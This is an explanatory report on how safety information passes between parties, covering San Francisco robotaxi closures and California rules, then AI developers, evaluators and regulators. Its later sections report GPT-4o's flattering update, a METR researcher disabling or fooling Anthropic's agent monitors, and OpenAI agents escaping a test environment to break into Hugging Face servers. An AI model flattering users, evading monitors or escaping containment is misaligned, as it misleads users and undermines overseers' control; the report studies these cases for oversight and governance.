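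Without these data nobody can measure how much harm the robotaxis did. The city found 42 separate reports of incidents between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff were too busy with the emergency to record many others. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. But a blackout disrupts traffic by itself, and people left idle by it may be more likely to complain about a stationary robotaxi. The city accepts that its records can't easily separate the fleet's effect from the outage's. The ambulance and the blocked fire unit are firmer evidence than the totals, because dispatchers logged the times as the events happened.

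### After the blackout

PG&E has promised new notification procedures and more joint training with the city. Waymo's staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals spike, and they can mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Replacing hundreds of separate answers with one status is a sound way to reduce the queue. But the status can become outdated because power returns in patches. PG&E had reconnected about 95,000 of the 130,000 customers who lost power by 23:00 on the first night, so a car must still follow a working traffic light even if its region is marked as blacked out.

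During storms in November 2026, several Waymo robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams before the company paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 18 November 2026). Before the next storms, Waymo stopped all service in the city from 04:00 on 23 November. This time the mayor knew about the pause and spoke about it publicly (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Parking the fleet in advance removes the need for most of the messages that failed in 2025, but it works only for forecast emergencies.

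## Telling driverless fleets which roads are closed

A driverless car can detect a road closure itself or receive a message about it. To detect a closure, its sensors have to pick up the cones, the signs or an officer's raised hand, and its software has to interpret them. A message has to go from whoever closed the road to the company operating the car, and then to the car. If a car drives through cones in plain view, its perception or judgement failed. If nobody told the company about a closure that the car could not see in time, the handoff of information failed. Some incidents involve both failures.

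### From a dispatcher to a car

The simplest message is a request to avoid an area. San Francisco's dispatchers sent two such requests about the Grant Avenue fire during the December 2025 blackout. A robotaxi still blocked a fire unit there, though it may have stopped before the first request arrived. California had not yet set a deadline for acting on these requests.

It has done so since 1 July 2026. An emergency geofencing directive is an electronic order from emergency officials to keep driverless vehicles out of an area. Under the statute, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, it works like this:

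1. An emergency agency tells the company that it wants to send directives. The company has 30 business days to explain how.
2. When an emergency happens, a dispatcher, police officer or other first responder identifies the area by address, junction or coordinates, and sets an initial duration.
3. The official sends the directive by any commonly available means.
4. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
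5. Cars inside the area drive out, and the others choose another route.
6. If the emergency lasts longer than expected, the official extends the directive.

The law puts a time limit only on steps 1 and 4. Thirty business days is about six weeks, so a fire department that first considers using directives during a large fire has no right to a working channel that day. The law also does not require the company to confirm that it has received a directive or to report that its cars have left, so the official who sent the directive has to look at the street to find out.

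The compulsory duration is an expiry time, like the one proposed for line 12, but the default after it expires is the riskier one. Once the status "line 12 is dead" expires, firefighters treat the line as live and stay clear. A road, however, counts as open again once its geofence expires, so if a busy dispatcher forgets to extend it, robotaxis may return while hoses are still lying across the street. A safer rule would require the company to ask the dispatcher before letting its cars back in.

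### Planned roadworks and the WZDx format

Most roadworks are not emergencies, so they need another channel. In the United States the common format is the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which the federal Department of Transportation developed with road agencies and companies. A WZDx feed is a regularly updated online file in which an agency lists each work zone's position, start and end times, and affected lanes. The feed can also show whether a time has been verified or is only planned.

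A contractor or the agency's own staff usually book a closure days ahead in the agency's system, which adds it to the feed. On the night, the crew has to report when it puts out the cones and when it removes them. The fleet company's computers then fetch the feed, match it to their own map and send the closure to the cars. In Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*, Berkeley transport researcher Scott Moura says agencies that manage construction are already working to supply data to exchanges that connect to vehicles.

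Suppose a crew has booked a lane from 22:00 to 05:00 but sets out its cones at 21:40. Unless someone reports this, the feed shows the lane as open for 20 minutes while people are standing in it. The crew finishes at 03:00 and leaves without reporting it, so the feed shows the lane as closed for two more hours. The first error could kill someone and the second causes some detours, so a cautious company would treat the lane as closed from, say, 21:00. But that margin doesn't help if a crew arrives two hours early or sets up at the wrong exit.

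A recent time stamp on the feed doesn't show that the entry for this lane is current. An agency can republish the file every minute while the entry still comes from last week's booking, just as FirstEnergy's paper charts could show an old reading with a new time. The company needs to know when somebody last checked the lane. Some arrow boards, the trailers whose flashing arrows steer traffic out of a lane, can report their own position and whether they are switched on. These reports show what is on the road instead of what someone planned, and the busy crew doesn't have to send them, but the crew must still remember to switch the board off.

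### What California's rules measure

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Besides the two-minute limit, they require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to report "immobilisations". The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the rules the most comprehensive in the country.

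| Duty | What the rule measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first responders within 30 seconds | Time until a person picks up | Time until the car moves |
| Direct the fleet out of an area within two minutes | Time from receiving the directive to instructing the fleet | Time until the last car has left |
| Report immobilisations | Stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the car | Stops that end when the car drives on by itself |

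The DMV announced that no car may enter the area and that any car inside must exit, but the rule is less strict. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft rules went further than the statute, and the department changed its definition so that a company "must issue direction to its fleet". A company can therefore meet the two-minute deadline while one of its cars is still parked across a fire station's driveway. Two minutes is also long enough for a car doing 25 mph to travel more than 4,000 feet. For comparison, the first fire unit reached Grant Avenue within four minutes in December.

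The 30-second rule is demanding because it applies to every call, not to the average. On the invented emergency line with 76 calls an hour, having six people instead of four would cut the average wait from 13 minutes to about 20 seconds, but one caller in six would still wait more than 30 seconds. Getting that share below 1% would take nine people. The statute also requires that whoever answers be able to stop the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it, an ability the old hotline apparently lacked.

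The definition of an immobilisation matters most after a large failure. Of the 1,593 stops Waymo reported for the December blackout, at most 63 would count as immobilisations, because only those ended with someone retrieving the car. Immobilisation reports must state how long the car stood and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the list of required contents in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) does not include whether anyone had warned the company about the area, so the reports will not show how often a handoff failed.

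The DMV can suspend a permit or, under the new rules, restrict a fleet's size, hours, area or type of road. Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's paper. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation. In July a San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars get in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

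### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and trapped shuttle buses. Some of the cars ran out of battery. Tow trucks could not get through the same traffic, and some cars took three to four hours to remove, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

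Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion and that it had worked closely with the city's Emergency Operations Center to clear its cars (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*). The mayor's office did not mention Waymo in its first statement. Two weeks later, Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary, attributing much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and to gaps in state rules. He also passed on reports that the manual overrides, which let police and firefighters move a car themselves, had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

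Uber blamed Waymo for blocking a few key roads. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes an email in which Uber reported that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 21:00, twice as bad as during an air show the previous October. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figures show how slow the traffic was but not what caused it. Videos of a long line of stalled Waymos on Edie Road, which feeds a roundabout in the park, are better evidence. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's legislature and a critic of robotaxis at big events, still called the Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things".

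Waymo's account implies that notice of the closures did not reach it in time, since it had expected those roads to be open. But Waymo did not say who closed them or when it found out, so outsiders cannot tell whether the notice came late or never came. The dead batteries are harder to blame on the closures, because a company has to monitor each of its cars continuously, and Waymo should have known which ones were running low.

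The organisers had set up a geofence in advance, but it did not prevent the gridlock. Neither the city nor Waymo nor Uber mentions an emergency directive in these accounts. A directive sent at 21:00 would probably have achieved little, because cars already stuck in the jam could not leave. It would have had to arrive while traffic was still moving, when the evening may not yet have looked like an emergency.

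According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), Lurie wants the state to make companies prove they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and cope with surges in traffic. The shared data would mostly flow from the company to the city. Dispatchers could use it to see where cars are stuck, which would have been useful in December, but it would not include the roads police had just closed, which the cars need to know.

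### Construction zones and a traffic break

The freeway incidents of 2026 were mostly a different kind of failure. Waymo described the first of them in a recall report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

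Waymo said that in the May incidents its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second is an error of judgement more than of perception, because the software may have detected the cones and rated driving between them as the lesser danger. Elliot Slade, a passenger who went through a construction zone in May, remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance as the car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A human driver would have been able to recognise the construction zone from those signs, lights and police without any data.

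Data might still have kept the cars away. Waymo calls the Phoenix zones "pre-planned", so somebody knew about them beforehand, but Waymo does not say in its report whether it had received the plans. Its remedy suggests a gap, since it introduced both new software for recognising construction zones and "operational changes" to identify planned ones better before its cars reach them. Seven cars also made much the same mistake in one day. If they came one after another, the first mistake could have been used to warn the rest, but Waymo gives no times.

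In June Waymo decided on the recall, which covered 3,871 cars, and on 25 June it began returning to freeways. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, California Highway Patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while someone clears the road ahead. Officers swerved into the gap to block the Waymo car.

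Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that there was no contact before or after it. Either way, nobody seems to have sent the car any data about the break. But it's hard to call this a failed handoff when officers had no practical way to make one. A traffic break moves along the road and may be over in minutes, and in the two minutes a company has to act on a directive, a car at 65 mph travels more than two miles. The only signal of the break was the patrol cars themselves. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break for the first time and slowing down without knowing what it was.

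| Date | What the car could see | Closure data |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | Signs closing the ramp | Someone had planned the closures; Waymo does not state whether it had the plans |
| 18 May, Bay Area | Cones | Not stated in Waymo's report |
| 4 July, Presidio | Stationary traffic | A geofence set in advance; Waymo says other closures were unplanned |
| 5 November, Route 101 | An active construction closure | Not stated in the DMV's reasons for its ban |
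| 6 November, Interstate 280 | Patrol cars blocking the lanes | Apparently none; the Highway Patrol reports no contact with Waymo |

On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it did so because the cars kept entering construction zones even after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. Under the old rules the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, but this time it left Waymo's city service running. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped commercial freeway rides in every other market too.

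Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The one on closed lanes lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, so there were many more than the two the DMV cited.

The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer stopped the car, but passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer. The software had registered the order to stop, but dropped it because the officer was no longer visible, even though the order still applied. A car that an officer has stopped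 should stay put until the officer, or someone else with authority, lets it go.

### Data feeds, sensors and agreed pauses

A data feed can report a closure long before any car reaches the first cone. A car that receives notice of a closed ramp at the start of its trip can take another route without having to interpret the sign at the ramp. The feed can also give the exact lanes and hours, and one entry reaches every car in the fleet.

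An error in a feed reaches every car that uses it. If an agency lists the wrong street as closed, hundreds of robotaxis may take the same detour, perhaps past the real roadworks. Feeds also omit whatever nobody has planned or reported, including the traffic breaks, burst water mains and fires where a stray car could do the most harm. A company that let its cars treat every road missing from the feed as open would be making the same mistake as FirstEnergy's controllers, who took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

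It is safer to treat a road as closed if either the feed or the sensors indicate a closure. If the sensors miss one closure in 1,000, the feed misses one in ten, and the misses are independent, a car misses only one closure in 10,000. It also makes more needless detours, because it acts on false closures from both sources. But the misses are probably not independent, because an improvised closure is missing from the feed and is also more likely to look unlike anything in the software's training. Better feeds will therefore help least with the closures that the sensors are most likely to miss. Federal regulators have emphasised perception. According to News Anyway, NHTSA listed cases in which driverless cars failed to recognise flares, cones and flashing lights in a letter of 8 July to the main developers.

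Cities can avoid much of the problem by agreeing with operators in advance to keep the cars away. For Fleet Week, a naval festival in October 2026, San Francisco announced that robotaxis could not enter part of the northern waterfront from 10:00 to 18:00 on three days, and excluded them from the whole Presidio. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* lists the boundaries street by street. Waymo also agreed with the city to pause service before the storms of late November, though the mayor announced this only the night before (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Even a few hours' notice leaves more time to correct a misunderstanding than the two minutes a directive allows. Agreements can also cover festivals and forecast storms, whereas the statute reserves the directive for sudden, unexpected events.

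The objection is that people need to travel during storms and festivals too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor interviewed by ABC7 San Francisco, accepts event bans as a short-term measure but points out that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician still has to reach the hospital. During Fleet Week these people could still take a taxi or an Uber into the closed area. Fewer such rides will be available in a city where robotaxis have replaced most human drivers, so a pause there would need a plan for who carries the passengers.

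## Safety information between AI developers, deployers, evaluators and regulators

Waymo develops the software that drives its cars, so news of a software change does not have to leave the company. Many other organisations use AI models that somebody else trained and can change without asking them.

Suppose the utility in the line 12 example gives its controllers a program that summarises the switching log. The software company that sells the program uses an AI developer's model through a cloud platform. One morning the developer updates its servers, and the summaries start to drop occasional words, so that "Line 12 is not earthed" becomes "Line 12 is earthed". A controller who spots the error can tell the software company. The developer may already know about the fault, but it has probably never heard of the utility.

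### What has to cross company lines

| Status | Who usually knows first | Who needs it | Usual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is running | Developer | Software company, deployer | The model name attached to each reply |
| What has changed | Developer | Everyone who uses the model, and evaluators who tested it earlier | Release notes, announcements |
| Known defects | Users, then the developer | Other deployers | Feedback buttons to the developer; a public status page back |
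| Which safeguards are on | Whoever switched them on or off | The other companies in the chain, evaluators | Documentation, contracts |
| Evaluation results | Developer or outside evaluator | Deployers, regulators | Published test summaries and risk reports |
| Incidents | The deployer, or the developer for its internal systems | Developer, regulators, other deployers | Support desks, legally required reports |

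A model's version name identifies only its weights, the numbers set during training. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has emphasised that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But the answers also depend on the servers, the software that picks each word, and any instructions or filters around the model, so they can get worse even when every reply carries the correct version name.

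Safeguards have no single owner. The developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, the cloud platform may add a filter, and the software company may switch that filter off because it blocks harmless questions. Each company knows its own layer and may assume the others are still in place. An evaluator's result also holds only for the version and safeguards tested, so an unannounced change can make it stale.

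### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

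The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new model, said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company launched it and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts had reached the people deciding on the launch, so this part of the case fits Turner's category of information that people had but did not use.

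OpenAI did not announce the change to customers because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. A user who found ChatGPT strangely agreeable on Friday had no official notice to check that impression against. The Decoder (2025) reports that on 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed up an earlier post by writing that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI published its detailed explanation on 2 May.

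In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if each person used it on only one day a week, that would average about 71 million people a day, though some would have used other models. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

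### Three faults at Anthropic

OpenAI recognised its problem within three days. Anthropic took weeks to untangle three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. All of them lay in the servers and software that run its models, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each one:

- *Misrouting.* Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts.
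- *Corruption.* Wrongly configured servers occasionally produced words that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in computer code.
- *Word selection.* The software that picks the next word sometimes overlooked the most probable one.

The dates when customers heard come from Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), and from a separate 29 August notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025).

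| Fault and model | Began | Fix or rollback | Customers told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September | 9 September |
| Corruption, Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August | 29 August |
| Corruption, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | Apparently 17 September |
| Word selection, Haiku 3.5 | 26 August | 4 September | 9 September |
| Word selection, Opus 3 | 26 August | 12 September | 12 September |

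Users noticed first and began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from the usual complaints. Willison points out that people who say a model has got worse often turn out to be wrong.

The misrouting at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, which helps to explain why the reports did not stand out. If 2% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones drew a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall complaint rate from 2% to 2.06%, too little to notice. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased the misrouting. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted, which would raise the complaint rate in this example to about 3.3%. Actual complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change.

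The fault was also worse for some people than the average indicated, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Others saw nothing unusual, so the reports contradicted one another.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Those rules protect customers, but they also make the company more dependent on customers to report problems.

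The word-selection fault began when engineers repaired an earlier problem. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and Anthropic spreads that calculation over many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different answers about which word was most probable, and that word sometimes dropped out of consideration. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for one form of this problem. On 26 August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which could return completely wrong results. That bug came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Nobody knew the workaround had this second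 effect, so nobody could have warned the people removing it.

Anthropic's notices were late, and one announced a fix before its rollout was complete. On 9 September the company wrote that it had rolled out the fix for the misrouting and that the incident was resolved. According to its later account, the rollout finished only by 16 September on its own platform and Google's cloud, and by 18 September on Amazon's. The fix may have reached most traffic by 9 September, but a customer who read "resolved" would have stopped looking for the fault.

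The incident page lists only Anthropic's own services as affected, but the misrouting also reached Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, though it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The software company in the line 12 example could have checked that page, found no mention of its cloud platform and assumed that its summaries were safe.

Anthropic responded better to a fault two months later. On 3 November 2025 a small fraction of answers from Haiku 4.5 began to deteriorate. Anthropic deployed a fix after about 20 hours and told customers the same day, according to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Outage in Claude* (2025). After the September faults the company had promised to test answer quality continuously on the systems customers use. One quick detection can't show that this promise made the difference, and customers again seem to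 have been told only after the fix.

### METR and the factor of two

Outsiders depend on the developer, or on an evaluator with access, for status information that customers can't observe, such as how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic has tied commitments to how much AI speeds up research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is a speedup large enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

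METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

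A factor of 1.97 is below two, so Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with that indicator. It was still misleading, because readers would assume the threshold was a safe distance away, while the private report described a result that could go either way. METR's best estimate for October was again about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide for anyone to responsibly give the public a plain "not yet".

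Anthropic's position comes mainly from a post by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by exactly how much. He did not address the wording of the August report in the post. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that sets the threshold.

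The public has to take much of METR's judgement on trust. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's staff, internal test scores and other private data. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up in AI R&D came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. But METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

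METR did at least have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Two weeks earlier, it had published another review under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto and no review appears, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing, found something that the company blocked, or never started. The absence of a review is easier to interpret when evaluators have the right to disclose redactions.

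Evaluators can also test whether an active safeguard works. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Before the exercise, the status "monitoring is on" was true but gave little indication of how much an intruder could get past the monitors.

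Developers can also revise their reports in response to reviews. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report because it expected the company to revise the public text along the lines the two had discussed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's access depends on particular people, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile that access can be. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

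Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports on an open letter in which the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

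OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors, whom it would embed in its work. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

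The two accounts could both be right that information went to an outside evaluator, but they differ on whether this was permitted and whether it was the true motive. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breach, so outsiders can't judge either point. The company may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private, and it may also have had a legitimate complaint about how somebody handled a document.

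The effect on communication with evaluators depends less on who is right than on what staff know. Those who still talk to evaluators know that three colleagues lost their jobs but not which message crossed the line, so their safest course is to share less. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator, and a named person who can quickly approve anything else, would protect both OpenAI's secrets and its staff.

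California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, gives only limited protection to staff who share safety information. It covers staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but not when they report it to private evaluators such as METR.

### Legal deadlines

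The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set most of the duties that have deadlines. A voluntary code of practice for the AI Act, published in July 2025, defines some of the Act's vaguer time limits in days. The RAISE Act resembles SB 53, and New York's governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to the California law.

| Law | Duty | Deadline | Applies from |
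|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Keep it current; answer further requests within 14 days under the code | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The same dates |
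| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

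The start date of the rules for high-risk systems is the least settled. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A company that still plans by the original text may be relying on outdated information.

Neither of the 2025 cases would clearly have triggered an incident report. In California, a critical safety incident involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and misrouted requests fall far short of that. A European regulator might have looked at the over-agreeable ChatGPT, since OpenAI itself mentioned mental health among its concerns, but a serious incident requires serious harm that somebody can link to the system. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most consequential AI failures look plausible,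 involve several components and develop slowly. Their perspective piece doesn't measure how common such failures are, but Anthropic's three faults fit the description well.

Even if the laws had applied, their deadlines would have been too long for OpenAI's update, which reached all users in about a day. OpenAI recognised the problem on Sunday 27 April. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on Wednesday, after OpenAI had restored the old version, and a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 May. A robotaxi company in California, by contrast, has two minutes to act on an order to avoid an area.

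Shorter deadlines would not have helped much with the misrouting either, because they run from when the company learns of an incident. The notice of 9 September came five weeks after the fault began, but within about two weeks of Anthropic opening its investigation in late August. Most of the delay was in recognising the fault, as it was on the pipeline at Marshall. A duty to monitor answer quality, or to publish a suspicion before confirming it, would have addressed that part of the delay.

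The incident reports also go to governments, and a utility that uses an AI model does not get a copy. California is due to publish a yearly summary from 2027, with the companies' names removed. Deployers may learn from it what kinds of incident occur, but it will not alert them to one in progress. The European duty to inform companies that build on a model is closer to what deployers need, but it concerns documentation and sets no deadline for announcing a new fault.

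*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Secrecy, length and false alarms

McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's assessment. He argues that the details are commercially valuable and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR worries about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

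This is a serious argument for hiding research methods from rivals, but a much weaker one for withholding the statuses that customers need, which are mostly dates, model names and symptoms. Anthropic's account of its three faults contained far more technical detail than it usually publishes, and a rival would gain little from learning that some requests had gone to the wrong servers. Governments could also see the evidence on research speed without anyone publishing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum standard under which companies would report directly to government. According to the paper, companies currently disclose such information voluntarily and by their own measures. For example, Anthropic has estimated that AI leads 26% of its research and development work, while OpenAI has reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every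 human workday, and these figures don't show which company has handed over more work to AI.

Security is sometimes a reason to limit who receives safety information, but rarely a reason not to share it at all. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would most improve the security of AI. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They had in mind a dedicated, trusted system between companies and government that would not publish weaknesses before they were fixed. Some authors work for firms that could profit from the paper's recommendations, though mainly from those on testing and auditing.

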